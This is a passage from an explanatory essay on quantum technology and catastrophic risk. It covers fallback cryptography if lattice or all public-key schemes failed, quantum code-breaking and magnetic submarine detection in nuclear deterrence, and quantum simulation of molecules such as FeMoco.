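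CIRG also advises using hybrids and making schemes easy to replace. A hybrid runs two key agreements and mixes the results, so an eavesdropper has to break both. The most common hybrid on the web combines ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method. This protects users if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on ordinary computers, but not if a quantum computer can break both parts. To protect against a quantum attack on lattices, a hybrid needs a second post-quantum scheme that isn't based on lattices.

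Making schemes replaceable has drawbacks too. An attacker may be able to trick a device that accepts several schemes into using the weakest, and the device's maker has to test every combination. Switching also requires a replacement scheme and a secure way to deliver it. An attacker who can forge the signature on an update can use the same delivery mechanism to install malicious software.

### If every lattice scheme failed

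If someone improved the new algorithm to work on all lattices, including unstructured ones, and a quantum computer existed that could run it, ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FN-DSA and FrodoKEM would all fail together. So would most methods for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, which some companies use to protect medical and financial records.

SLH-DSA signatures would survive, because they use only hash functions. HQC, a key-agreement scheme that NIST has chosen as a backup, would also survive. In response to an earlier, mistaken claim against lattices, fprox made this point about HQC in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* HQC hides messages with deliberate errors that only the owner of the private key can efficiently correct. McEliece, a scheme from 1978, works similarly and has withstood nearly 50 years of attacks. Its smallest recommended public key is about 261,000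 bytes, which is awkward for a web page but manageable for a link between two banks.

The world would therefore have replacements for both encryption and signatures, but would need time to install them. Chrome turned on post-quantum key agreement by default in 2024, and Cloudflare's figure passed 65% about two years later. A second switch could go faster on the web, because engineers have done one recently and would be more frightened. Power stations, vehicles and industrial equipment would take much longer.

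The harm would also depend on whether the algorithm or a large enough quantum computer came first. If cryptographers learned that lattices were weak several years before such a computer existed, they would face an expensive second migration, and some secrets would eventually leak. If the computer came first and its owner found the algorithm in secret, the owner could forge updates for devices that relied on ML-DSA. But this would require two independent achievements, and the owner would face the same obstacles to causing lasting damage as someone attacking RSA.

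### If no public-key encryption were safe

It would be even worse if HQC, McEliece and every other known form of public-key encryption failed too. They all rely on problems that are easy to solve with the private key and hard without it, and mathematicians know only a few such problems. In 1995, the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo used the name Minicrypt for an imaginary world that has secure hash functions and ciphers but no public-key encryption.

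Digital signatures would still work in that world, because they can be built from hash functions alone. Hash-based schemes such as SLH-DSA could protect software updates, websites and payment instructions, so forging software, the most physically dangerous use of a code-breaking quantum computer, would remain preventable. AES encryption would also still work.

| Protection | If every lattice scheme failed | If no public-key encryption were safe |
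|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM and FrodoKEM | Lost | Lost |
| ML-DSA and FN-DSA | Lost | Lost |
| HQC and McEliece | Safe | Lost |
| SLH-DSA | Safe | Safe |
| AES with keys shared in advance | Safe | Safe |

Two strangers could no longer set up a secret connection over the open internet. Hash functions offer only a weak substitute, which Ralph Merkle proposed in the 1970s. If the two users each do N steps of work, an eavesdropper with ordinary computers needs about N² steps to learn their key. An eavesdropper running Grover search on a quantum computer could need only about N, which removes the users' advantage.

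People would have to share keys in advance, as some large systems already require. Every mobile phone's SIM card holds a symmetric key that the network operator also has. If 10,000 banks each needed a separate key for every other bank, they would have to deliver about 50 million keys. With a central key service, each bank would need only one key, shared with the service, which would then issue temporary keys for every conversation. The service could read everything, but the banks could reduce this danger by combining keys from several independent services, so that all of them would have to collude to read the messages.

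Quantum key distribution could also secure links between a limited number of important sites. The NSA declined to support it for national security systems in 2022 because post-quantum cryptography was cheaper and easier to maintain, according to The Quantum Insider's *NSA Releases Future Quantum-Resistant (QR) Algorithm Requirements for National Security Systems* (2022). That reasoning would no longer apply if post-quantum encryption had failed. The sites could authenticate each other with hash-based signatures or short shared keys.

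These arrangements would be expensive, and the greatest harm would be to private communication, because journalists, small companies and ordinary people would depend on key services that governments could pressure or hack. But a modern economy can function without public-key encryption. Banks exchanged payment messages electronically in the late 1970s using keys they had agreed in advance, years before public-key methods came into commercial use.

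The only greater failure would be to lose hash functions and symmetric ciphers as well. A fast, practical method for solving every problem whose answers are easy to check would break those too. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, and Sabin reports speculation that AI could soon settle it. Most researchers have long expected that P does not equal NP, and even a proof that they are equal might not provide a usable method. Even if one were found, two parties could still encrypt messages with a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. No amount of computing power can break a one-time pad, but the parties need a way to deliver the keys.

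A sudden loss of public-key encryption would still be dangerous during the switch to other methods, particularly if a code-breaking quantum computer were already running and most devices still relied on RSA, elliptic curves or lattices. The best preparation is for manufacturers to build a hash-based way of checking updates into equipment that will stay in service for decades. They could then repair it safely even if every other public-key scheme had failed.

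## Code-breaking, submarine detection and nuclear deterrence

An economic collapse or a long power cut would threaten humanity's survival mainly by leading to something worse, such as nuclear war. Some writers argue that quantum technology could also raise the risk of nuclear war directly, by weakening the forces that countries rely on to deter an attack. They argue that quantum computers could break military codes and quantum sensors could find hidden submarines.

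### Why countries hide nuclear weapons at sea

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation, on the reasoning that a government will not launch a nuclear attack if it expects to suffer one in return. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025) explains that this threat fails against an enemy who expects to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons before that country can fire them. A country has second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive any such attack for it to retaliate.

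A submarine carrying ballistic missiles can hide in the open ocean for months, whereas missile silos and bomber bases are easy to find on satellite photographs. Coy notes that a submarine is not especially difficult to destroy once found, so its safety depends almost entirely on concealment. The European Leadership Network's *Quantum Technology and Submarine Near-Invulnerability* (2020), an early warning about quantum sensors, describes missile submarines as the "epitome of strategic stability" for this reason.

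Vulnerable weapons are dangerous because they make striking first more attractive. Suppose a government rates the damage from an enemy's full attack at 100, and expects damage of 30 from the weakened retaliation if it strikes first and destroys most of the enemy's weapons. The expected damage from waiting is 100 times the probability that the enemy is about to attack, so striking first looks better once that probability exceeds 30%. If the enemy also has submarines that would survive the strike and raise the damage from retaliation to 95, striking first looks better only when the probability exceeds 95%.

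The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that such fears can reinforce each other. Each government knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives it a reason to raise its own estimate of p. Real leaders do not decide on war by arithmetic, and many would refuse to start a nuclear war at any value of p. But the example shows why a country may be in danger when its enemy's weapons are vulnerable, as well as when its own are.

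A government that lost confidence in its submarines could take less drastic steps than attacking, such as building more weapons or planning to launch its land-based missiles as soon as it detected an incoming attack. Such a launch plan would leave only minutes to recognise a false alarm. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm.

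### The codes around nuclear weapons

Some writers fear that a quantum computer could break into nuclear command systems or unlock the weapons. *Nuclear Security at Risk*, published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warns of disaster for the cryptographic networks that protect nuclear command. An article from CISS, a Pakistani think tank, suggests that a quantum computer could decrypt permissive action links, the electronic locks that stop anyone from detonating a weapon without the right code.

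Public descriptions of these locks do not support that suggestion. An operator enters a short code into equipment attached to the weapon, and newer American versions disable themselves after a few wrong attempts. A 12-digit code has a trillion possible values, and an ordinary computer that had some way to test them could try them all in 17 minutes at a billion a second. The protection comes from the limit on attempts and the guards around the weapon, not from a difficult calculation. Shor's algorithm needs a public key, and a lock like this has none. Grover search would have to run the lock's own test on a superposition of codes, which a physical lock cannot accept.

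Launch orders also seem to depend mainly on secrets that sender and receiver already share. According to former US launch officers, the president proves their identity with codes on a printed card, and a command centre then sends a message about 150 characters long. The crews compare part of it with sealed codes from a locked safe. As an even simpler safeguard, each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

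Governments keep the other details of nuclear command secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that it uses public-key cryptography. According to *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, classified communications typically use symmetric encryption for the messages themselves. But public-key methods are still common for setting up connections and authenticating equipment. Their role in nuclear command may also grow, because newer systems depend more on networks and software updates than older ones, such as the US Air Force system that used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

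The systems around nuclear forces are more exposed. Lindsay (2020), in *Surviving the Quantum Cryptocalypse*, notes that American military staff log on to classified and unclassified networks with a card that holds public-key credentials. An enemy who could forge those credentials might read or change logistics records, install malicious software, or send false information from a senior official's real account. Repair schedules and crew lists could suggest when a submarine would leave port, but they would not show where it went, because a missile submarine on patrol receives messages but sends almost none.

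Forging a convincing attack warning would be harder. The United States checks satellite warnings against ground-based radar, so a forger would have to deceive several separate systems at once. In November 1979, someone loaded a training exercise into the main US warning computers, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected any missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

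Cutting communications is probably the more serious danger. A malicious update could disable transmitters at a critical moment, so that a surviving submarine never received the order to retaliate. The United States protects against this with several kinds of radio link, including aircraft that trail antennas kilometres long. An attacker would need to disable all of them, and even then could not rule out that a submarine commander had instructions for that situation.

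### What secret code-breaking did to past rivalries

A secret lead in code-breaking could matter even if it had no effect on weapons. Lindsay quotes a warning from the NSA's general counsel that a country might hold such a lead for several years while its rivals kept trusting their codes. Lindsay adds that states with a temporary advantage are often tempted to act before an opponent can catch up.

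The Allies had such a lead in the Second World War. They used the name Ultra for intelligence from high-level German messages, including those enciphered with Enigma. The historian Harry Hinsley, who had worked on Ultra, estimated that it shortened the war by at least two years. But in February 1942, the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the British could not read their messages for ten months. During that time, German code-breakers were reading the cipher that Allied convoys used.

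Knowing an enemy's plans did not guarantee victory either. In May 1941, the Allied commander on Crete had detailed decrypts of the German invasion plan and still lost the island. Lindsay's companion article, *Demystifying the Quantum Threat* (2020), argues similarly that even with a quantum computer, intelligence staff would still have to pick out the important messages from a vast number of decrypts and get them to the right people in time.

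Venona was an American project to read Soviet telegrams from the 1940s. The Soviet Union had encrypted them with one-time pads, which would have been unbreakable if it had not printed some pages twice. From 1946, code-breakers recovered parts of about 3,000 messages, many of them several years old. They identified spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb. Venona is the closest historical match to "harvest now, decrypt later", and it mainly exposed spies and deepened mistrust.

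American code-breakers were also reading some current Soviet messages, but the Soviet Union changed many of its systems in 1948, probably because an agent in the US code-breaking service had warned it. After that, the United States had little insight into high-level Soviet communications, and it was surprised when North Korea invaded the South in 1950. Losing a code-breaking lead can be more dangerous than never having had one, if a government has come to depend on it.

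Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of its products. They passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War of 1982. In 1986, President Reagan revealed that the United States had intercepted Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, and used them to justify air strikes on Libya. The disclosure made Iran, another customer, suspicious of its own machines, but the operation continued until 2018.

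India and Pakistan were also customers of Crypto AG, and both became nuclear powers while the company was under American control. The United States could apparently read some of their messages for decades, and no one launched a nuclear attack as a result. However, the United States was not the main enemy of either country, and the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. None of these cases involved long-term access to the nuclear command codes of a country's chief rival, so they give only limited reassurance about a quantum computer that provided such access.

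### How code-breaking could calm a crisis

Code-breaking can also make war less likely if it shows that an opponent is not planning to attack. In the calculation above, a leader who read the enemy's orders and found no preparations for war would lower their estimate of p. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) similarly say in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that cyber espionage may stabilise a rivalry by making it more transparent.

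Learning a rival's secrets may have reduced the risk of war in the past. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, American code-breakers read instructions telling Japan's negotiators how small a fleet they could accept. The United States held out for that limit, and the resulting treaty slowed a naval arms race. In November 1983, when some Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a nuclear attack, an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported that no attack was coming. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war that month and how much the spy's report mattered.

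The calming effect depends on what the messages contain and whether the reader believes them. Armed forces prepare plans for wars they hope never to fight, and a nervous leader might mistake such a plan for a decision to fight. Secret code-breaking also reassures only the side that does it. If the other side discovered the breach during a crisis, it might change its codes at once, and the sudden loss of readable messages could look like preparation for war. Japan learned about the 1921 decrypts ten years later from a code-breaker's memoir, which caused outrage there and led the country to improve its codes.

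### Why magnetic detection works only at short range

Writers often confuse quantum sensors with quantum computers. A quantum sensor uses atoms or small circuits to measure something in its surroundings, such as gravity or a magnetic field. It cannot run Shor's algorithm, and a code-breaking quantum computer would not detect a submarine. The summary of 19FortyFive's *2 Words Could Mean the End of the ‘Stealth’ Submarine Age*, for example, says that quantum computing is redefining submarine warfare, but the devices it describes are sensors.

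A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and navies have looked for such distortions since the Second World War using magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. The Earth's field is around 50,000 nanotesla (billionths of a tesla, the standard unit). A common quantum magnetometer uses a laser to probe a gas of rubidium atoms, which absorb energy at a frequency that depends on the field. For one form of rubidium, the frequency changes by about 7 cycles a second for each nanotesla.

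The distortion fades very quickly. At distances much greater than its length, a submarine acts like a small bar magnet, and the strongest field it produces at a distance r is

B = μ₀m / (2πr³),

where m is the strength of the magnet and μ₀ is a constant of nature. Coy modelled a new American missile submarine as a steel ellipsoid 171 metres long and found that m would be roughly a million ampere square metres. The table gives the resulting field in picotesla (thousandths of a nanotesla).

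| Distance | Strongest field from the submarine | Sensitivity needed, compared with 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 200 picotesla | 1 |
| 2 km | 25 picotesla | 8 times greater |
| 5 km | 1.6 picotesla | 125 times greater |
| 10 km | 0.2 picotesla | 1,000 times greater |
| 100 km | 0.0002 picotesla | 1,000,000 times greater |

A magnetic sensor must be eight times as sensitive to double its range, so one that is ten times as sensitive reaches only about 2.2 times as far. Many navies already use quantum magnetometers. One American helicopter sensor uses helium atoms, and its maker claims a range of 1,200 metres. The most sensitive laboratory devices could in theory detect a submarine at around 10 kilometres. Coy treats this figure as an upper limit, as do Fetter and Sankaran.

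Natural noise shortens the range further. The Earth's field varies constantly, partly because of particles from the Sun, and rocks in the seabed have their own magnetic fields. Coy cites a test with an aircraft-mounted sensor in which random fluctuations of about 10 picotesla remained after computers had removed as much noise as they could. By the formula above, a submarine's field falls to that level at 2.7 kilometres. A more sensitive instrument would measure the noise more precisely but not remove it.

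Navies can also reduce a submarine's magnetic field. They regularly demagnetise hulls and can use onboard electric coils to cancel part of the remaining field. The Soviet Union also built some submarines from titanium, which is not magnetic. Fetter and Sankaran report a common assumption that such methods can remove 95 to 99% of the field. Because of the cube law, even a 99% reduction shortens the detection range only by a factor of 4.6, but this would still cut a range of 10 kilometres to about 2.

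### What the tests have shown

The Star's *China unveils drone-mounted quantum device for submarine detection in South China Sea* (2025) describes one of the best-known recent tests, which Chinese researchers reported in April 2025. They hung a rubidium magnetometer on a 20-metre cable below a drone and surveyed an area of sea about 400 by 300 metres off Weihai. The sensor works at any angle to the Earth's magnetic field, while older designs have blind spots, which are a particular problem near the equator.

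The device has a designed sensitivity of 8 picotesla, but the survey's accuracy after correction was 849 picotesla, about a hundred times worse. By the formula above, these figures correspond to ranges of about 2.9 kilometres and 620 metres. The comparison is rough because accuracy across a whole map differs from the ability to detect a sudden change while flying past a submarine. The article reports no detection of a submarine, and the published trials did not include extreme conditions. It also mentions a more sensitive type of sensor, but Coy notes that it needs shielding and works only over a limited range of conditions.

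Other quantum sensors look less promising. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a gravity sensor could detect a submarine from a few hundred metres away at best, although the submarine's mass would be very difficult to hide. Quantum radar uses linked particles of light to pick out faint reflections from background noise. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises scepticism about claims that it will be a "submarine killer". SIPRI also rejects the idea of tracking submarines with quantum sensors on satellites, because the sensors would not be sensitive or precise enough.

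In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, the most thorough recent assessment, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, lasers, advanced sonar and AI. He concluded that a threat to missile submarines is "highly unlikely" to emerge in the coming decades. Only AI that analyses underwater sound offered a real but gradual improvement. An earlier summary of his research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains that quantum sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection.

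A 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, argues that magnetometers, satellites and drone ships could leave submarines few places to hide. It predicts that quantum magnetometers will be orders of magnitude more sensitive than older ones. Even if that is right, a thousandfold improvement in sensitivity would increase detection range only tenfold, and only if engineers could also remove the noise. The argument is stronger for several technologies working together, since a sonar network could detect an object and a magnetometer could then help confirm that it was a submarine.

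### The size of the ocean

A short detection range matters because the search area is so large. According to Fetter and Sankaran, American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres, about four fifths of the world's ocean, and still reach targets in Russia. A sensor with a range of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so monitoring the whole area continuously would take nearly 4 million sensors.

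Drones could search the area with fewer sensors. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour, with a sensor of the same range, would scan a strip 10 kilometres wide, or 28,800 square kilometres a day. Covering the whole patrol area daily would take more than 10,000 drones in the air at all times, roughly as many as there are airliners in flight. The results would also go out of date quickly, because a submarine travelling at 20 knots could be nearly 900 kilometres away by the next day's scan.

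This argument is less reassuring for countries with small fleets or confined waters. Britain and France may each have only one missile submarine at sea, so an enemy would need to find and follow only that one, perhaps from port. Chinese submarines have to pass through straits to reach the open Pacific. Fetter and Sankaran think a line of quantum magnetometers across a narrow route such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, could detect passing submarines. But they add that only a nuclear-powered underwater drone could keep up with a missile submarine for a whole patrol, and that the submarine could release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys.

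A disarming attack would also have to destroy every submarine and land-based missile before any could fire. Missing one submarine would ruin the plan, because a single American submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. The attacker would have to trust a search system that it had never been able to test in war.

### Quantum navigation and more accurate missiles

Quantum sensors may help submarines more than they threaten them. A submerged submarine cannot receive satellite navigation signals, so it estimates its position from its own movements. Small errors build up, so it occasionally has to come near the surface to correct them. SIPRI expects quantum navigation to let submarines stay deeper for longer. In 2025, the Australian company Q-CTRL tested a system that finds its position by comparing the local magnetic field with a map, and reported errors up to 50 times smaller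 than those of a conventional system.

Quantum sensors could also make missiles more accurate, which is often overlooked in public discussion. Fetter and Sankaran think practical quantum navigation is likely within 10 to 20 years. They estimate that a warhead with quantum navigation that could also steer during its final descent might land within a few metres of its target, compared with about 100 metres today. The distance at which an explosion can crush a missile silo grows only with the cube root of its power, so a warhead ten times as accurate can destroy the same silo with a thousandth of the explosive power.

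An attack on American missile silos with today's warheads could kill an estimated 1 to 7 million people, mostly through radioactive fallout. With very small, accurate warheads, the same attack might kill 10,000 to 40,000, and the lower death toll could make a leader more willing to attack. Bomber bases and deeply buried command posts would still require large warheads, so an attack on all nuclear forces would kill several million people. The risk of retaliation from surviving submarines would also remain a strong reason not to attack.

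### The American and Chinese programmes

People in China and the United States have worried about a decisive lead in quantum computing for more than a decade. In 2014, a Chinese military newspaper quoted by SIPRI compared an army without quantum computers to a blind man fighting an opponent who can see. *Is China seeking “quantum surprise?”* (Kania, 2018) brought the idea of a sudden Chinese breakthrough to American readers and also warned about hype.

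Governments are spending heavily, though nobody has reliable totals. SIPRI lists announced public investments of $15.3 billion for China and $7.7 billion for the United States by mid-2025. Other estimates of Chinese spending go as low as $4 billion. The American figure excludes spending by private companies, which built the leading machines there.

Freymann (2026) judges in *The Quantum Revolution* that the United States leads in quantum computers and China in quantum communication, and that the American lead in sensing has narrowed considerably since 2022. China's quantum communication network covers about 12,000 kilometres, according to SIPRI, and the country's armed forces are among its main users. The network is for quantum key distribution, so it could help China protect its own messages but not decrypt anyone else's. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* expresses doubt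 that the network offers a significant advantage even in protecting messages, because properly encrypted messages are already unreadable to an eavesdropper.

China does not look far behind the United States in quantum computing. In 2025, Chinese researchers presented a processor with as many qubits as Google's Willow. At the end of that year, about a year after Google, a Chinese team also showed that larger error-correcting codes work better, though its processor improved less with each increase in code size. A lead of a year or two could still matter if a machine first became able to break encryption during that time.

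China is also building a network of underwater sensors and drones. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) warned that greater Chinese undersea capacity would make it much harder to deter China over Taiwan, although he stressed that public evidence about the programme is limited. He was mainly concerned about American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines and would operate near China in a war. Without them, the United States could lose a battle, but its missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away.

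### Export controls and the fear of surprise

The United States has tried to protect its lead by restricting exports. In September 2024, it began to require licences to sell many foreign buyers quantum computers with at least 34 qubits and low enough error rates, or some of the equipment needed to build them. Britain, France and several other allies adopted similar rules. Separate American rules restrict investment in Chinese quantum companies.

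These controls can probably delay a rival but not stop one. Freymann notes that Europe and Japan make critical refrigerators, lasers and detectors, and that no country is self-sufficient. That gives the allies some influence and China a strong reason to make its own parts. In a 2020 article for War on the Rocks, the physicist Michael Biercuk, who founded Q-CTRL, opposed new export controls on such immature technology because research still depended on international cooperation. His argument has weakened as the machines have improved. But controls can also reduce contact with foreign scientists and suppliers, who are among the people most likely to notice a secret project.

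A mistaken belief in a lead can also do harm. In October 2024, newspapers reported that Chinese scientists had broken "military grade encryption" with a quantum computer, which caused alarm in the United States, according to The Wire China's *The Quantum Panic* (2025). The researchers had studied three small ciphers intended for simple devices, not AES, and had used a specialised machine from the Canadian company D-Wave that cannot run Shor's algorithm.

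Mistakes of this kind can drive an arms race. In the late 1950s, American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States planned a large build-up. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles. *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* (Rand, 2023) recommends that governments reduce such uncertainty by clarifying how they use advanced computers in strategic settings, even if their rivals do not.

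A code-breaking lead would probably not last as long as a lead in weapons, because the other side can end it by replacing its vulnerable cryptography, without building a quantum computer. Lindsay calls the quantum threat a "self-denying" prophecy, because the more people believe in it, the harder they work to prevent it. In 2020, he was cautiously optimistic that the new cryptography would be ready before a code-breaking quantum computer. The migration to new cryptography has since made progress, but the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break the old cryptography has fallen much faster than he could have expected.

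Large countries are the most likely to finish the change in time. SIPRI warns that states with fewer resources may remain exposed to more advanced ones, and says India's growing technical advantage over Pakistan could cause instability. The risk there may be greater than between the United States and China, because India and Pakistan share a border that missiles can cross in minutes, and neither has a large fleet of missile submarines.

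### What would make nuclear war more likely

Quantum sensors could threaten the large submarine fleets only if they worked at ranges of perhaps 100 kilometres, and even then it would take thousands of them to cover the ocean. At that distance, a submarine's magnetic field is about 50,000 times weaker than the noise that remained in the aircraft test. Nobody has proposed a credible way to remove so much noise. Detecting submarines in a few straits is much more plausible, and would mainly threaten countries with small fleets.

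A code-breaking quantum computer would undermine nuclear deterrence only if it gave an attacker the locations of mobile weapons or a dependable way to stop launch orders from arriving. Fetter and Sankaran judged that quantum computers were unlikely to affect strategic stability much before the mid-2040s. They wrote before the recent designs for smaller machines, so they now seem too confident about the timing. Pre-shared codes are a better reason to expect a limited effect, provided governments keep public-key cryptography out of the most important links or replace it in time.

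Fear of quantum technology could raise the risk of nuclear war even if the technology could not break military codes or find submarines. A government that wrongly believed its enemy could track its submarines or forge its orders might put its missiles on higher alert, making a false alarm more likely to start a war. This seems the most realistic way for quantum technology to contribute to nuclear war over the next decade or two.

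Researchers disagree about whether a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than 5 billion people. Other scientists argue that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Even if the 2022 estimate is right, billions of people would survive, and some countries in the southern hemisphere might still feed themselves. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If quantum technology made such a war a tenth more likely, it would add about 1 in 10,000 to the existential risk.

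## The argument that quantum simulation speeds up dangerous science

Nuclear war is only a small part of the total risk in Ord's estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from misaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. In 2022, Benjamin Schiffer, a quantum computing researcher in Munich, argued that quantum computers could increase both risks by speeding up scientific research.

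### Schiffer's premises

Schiffer thought code-breaking with Shor's algorithm was unlikely to affect existential risk much, because other kinds of encryption could replace the kinds it breaks. His example was lattice-based cryptography, whose future is now less certain, but the other replacements support the same conclusion.

He looked instead for applications that would make an impossible calculation possible, because their effects could be sudden. This requires an exponential speedup or something close to it. Of the few algorithms thought to offer one, he considered quantum simulation the most important, since it could shorten research on medicines, chemicals and materials. His general argument has four steps:

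1. The present level of existential risk is unsustainable, and most of it comes from technology.
2. Quantum simulation will speed up technology, because researchers will be able to test molecules and materials on a computer instead of in slow, costly experiments.
3. Humanity's ability to control dangerous technology may not improve as quickly.
4. Existential risk will therefore rise.

The claim that the risk is unsustainable comes from Ord, who put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6 and the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000. If the total stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. These are one philosopher's guesses, but Schiffer's argument would also work with much lower figures.

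There is some evidence that governance lags behind the science. In May 2024, the US government issued a policy for overseeing research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. It has since rescinded the policy, according to the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity*. The document also describes a workshop on voluntary guidance for biological research done on computers.

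The argument's weak point is the inference that faster technology means higher risk. Many protections against catastrophe, such as vaccines and air filters, are also technologies, and quantum simulation might speed those up too. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year until better defences nearly eliminate it in 50 years, for a total of 9.5% over that time. If quantum simulation raised the yearly risk to 0.22% and didn't speed up the defences, the total would be 10.4%. If it also brought the defences forward by five years, the total would be 9.4%, slightly lower than without quantum simulation. The argument therefore depends on which technologies quantum simulation would speed up, and by how much.

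### How a quantum computer simulates a molecule

Chemists most often want a molecule's ground-state energy, the lowest energy its electrons can have. Comparing this energy for different arrangements of the atoms shows which reactions are likely and how fast they go. The usual target is "chemical accuracy", an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which still changes the predicted speed of a reaction at room temperature by a factor of about five.

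The first step is to encode the molecule in qubits. Electrons occupy regions called orbitals, each with room for two electrons of opposite spin. A simple encoding uses one qubit for each place an electron could be, with 1 for occupied and 0 for empty. The simplest model of a hydrogen molecule has two orbitals, so it needs four qubits. The string 1100 means both electrons are in the lower-energy orbital, and 0011 means both are in the higher-energy one. The ground state is a superposition in which 1100 has a probability of about 99% and 0011 about 1%.

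The machine then prepares a starting state that resembles the ground state. The resemblance matters because the final measurement finds the ground-state energy only with a probability equal to the ground state's share, or "weight", in the starting state. For hydrogen, the state 1100 is good enough because the ground state's weight in it is about 99%.

Next, the machine applies operations that imitate how the electrons' state changes over time. A state with a definite energy keeps its form, but its amplitude turns steadily, like the arrows in the earlier example of Shor's algorithm. The higher the energy, the faster the amplitude turns, so the machine finds the energy by measuring the rate of turning.

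To read out this rate, the machine uses a second group of qubits as a clock. Three qubits can hold an equal superposition of the times 0 to 7. Suppose the amplitude turns through ⅜ of a circle in each unit of time. The machine then applies the quantum Fourier transform to the clock, which combines the contributions from all eight times. These add up for the result 3 and cancel for the other seven results, so the measurement gives 3. The operator reads this as a rate of ⅜ and converts it into an energy. Each extra clock qubit doubles the precision but doubles the longest time the machine must simulate, so making the error ten times smaller takes about ten times as long.

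### Why ordinary computers run out of memory

An ordinary computer that tracks every amplitude of 50 qubits must store 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 1.1 million billion. At 16 bytes each, they take up 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes). De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 qubits on 16,384 processors in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*. Together, the processors had only an eighth of the necessary memory, so the team compressed each amplitude to 2 bytes and lost some precision.

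Each additional qubit doubles the memory an ordinary computer needs to store a molecule's state. A molecule that needs 108 qubits would take about 5 × 10³³ bytes, more than any ordinary computer could store. A quantum computer needs only 108 logical qubits to hold the same state, plus others to work on it. This is why people often call chemistry a natural use for quantum computers.

But chemists don't usually need every amplitude, because most arrangements of the electrons contribute almost nothing. Instead, they look for the arrangements that matter, or for a compact formula that approximates the whole state. Quantum computers therefore have to compete with these approximations.

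### The newest estimates for FeMoco

The usual test case is FeMoco, a cluster of 18 atoms (seven iron, nine sulfur, one molybdenum and one carbon). It is the part of a bacterial enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which plants can use. Factories make ammonia for fertiliser at high temperature and pressure, using 1 to 2% of the world's energy, so chemists want to know how bacteria make it at room temperature. Researchers use two simplified models of FeMoco's electrons, one with 54 orbitals (108 qubits) and one with 76 (152 qubits).

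In *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, estimated that 89,000 superconducting qubits could find the ground-state energy of the smaller model in under a month. With 1.1 million qubits, it would take 1.1 hours. Their previous design needed 3.2 million qubits and about three hours. For the larger model, that earlier design needed 4.5 million qubits and 8.6 hours. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) reproduced these figures to within 3%.

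The smallest estimate comes from Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) at Alice & Bob, the company behind the cat-qubit design for breaking RSA. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, they calculated that 6,808 cat qubits could handle the smaller model in 23.6 hours. This assumes about one bit flip in 10¹⁶ operations. At one in 10¹¹, the machine would need about 12,000 qubits.

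| Design | FeMoco model | Physical qubits | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues, smallest | 54 orbitals | 89,000 | Under a month |
| Low and colleagues, most efficient | 54 orbitals | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 orbitals | 6,808 cat qubits | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 76 orbitals | 7,462 cat qubits | 3.3 days |

Alice & Bob's design for breaking RSA-2048 needs about three times as many cat qubits as simulating FeMoco. Machines that can simulate FeMoco could therefore arrive before machines that can break RSA-2048. Schiffer was right to treat simulation as a realistic use of the first large quantum computers.

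### Whether chemistry offers an exponential speedup

In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) used ordinary computers to estimate the ground-state energy of the larger FeMoco model to about chemical accuracy, before any quantum computer had done so. They realised that the difficulty lay in choosing between many competing states, each fairly simple. They ranked 78,750 possible arrangements of the electrons with quick approximations, then studied the best ones with two more precise methods, which agreed closely.

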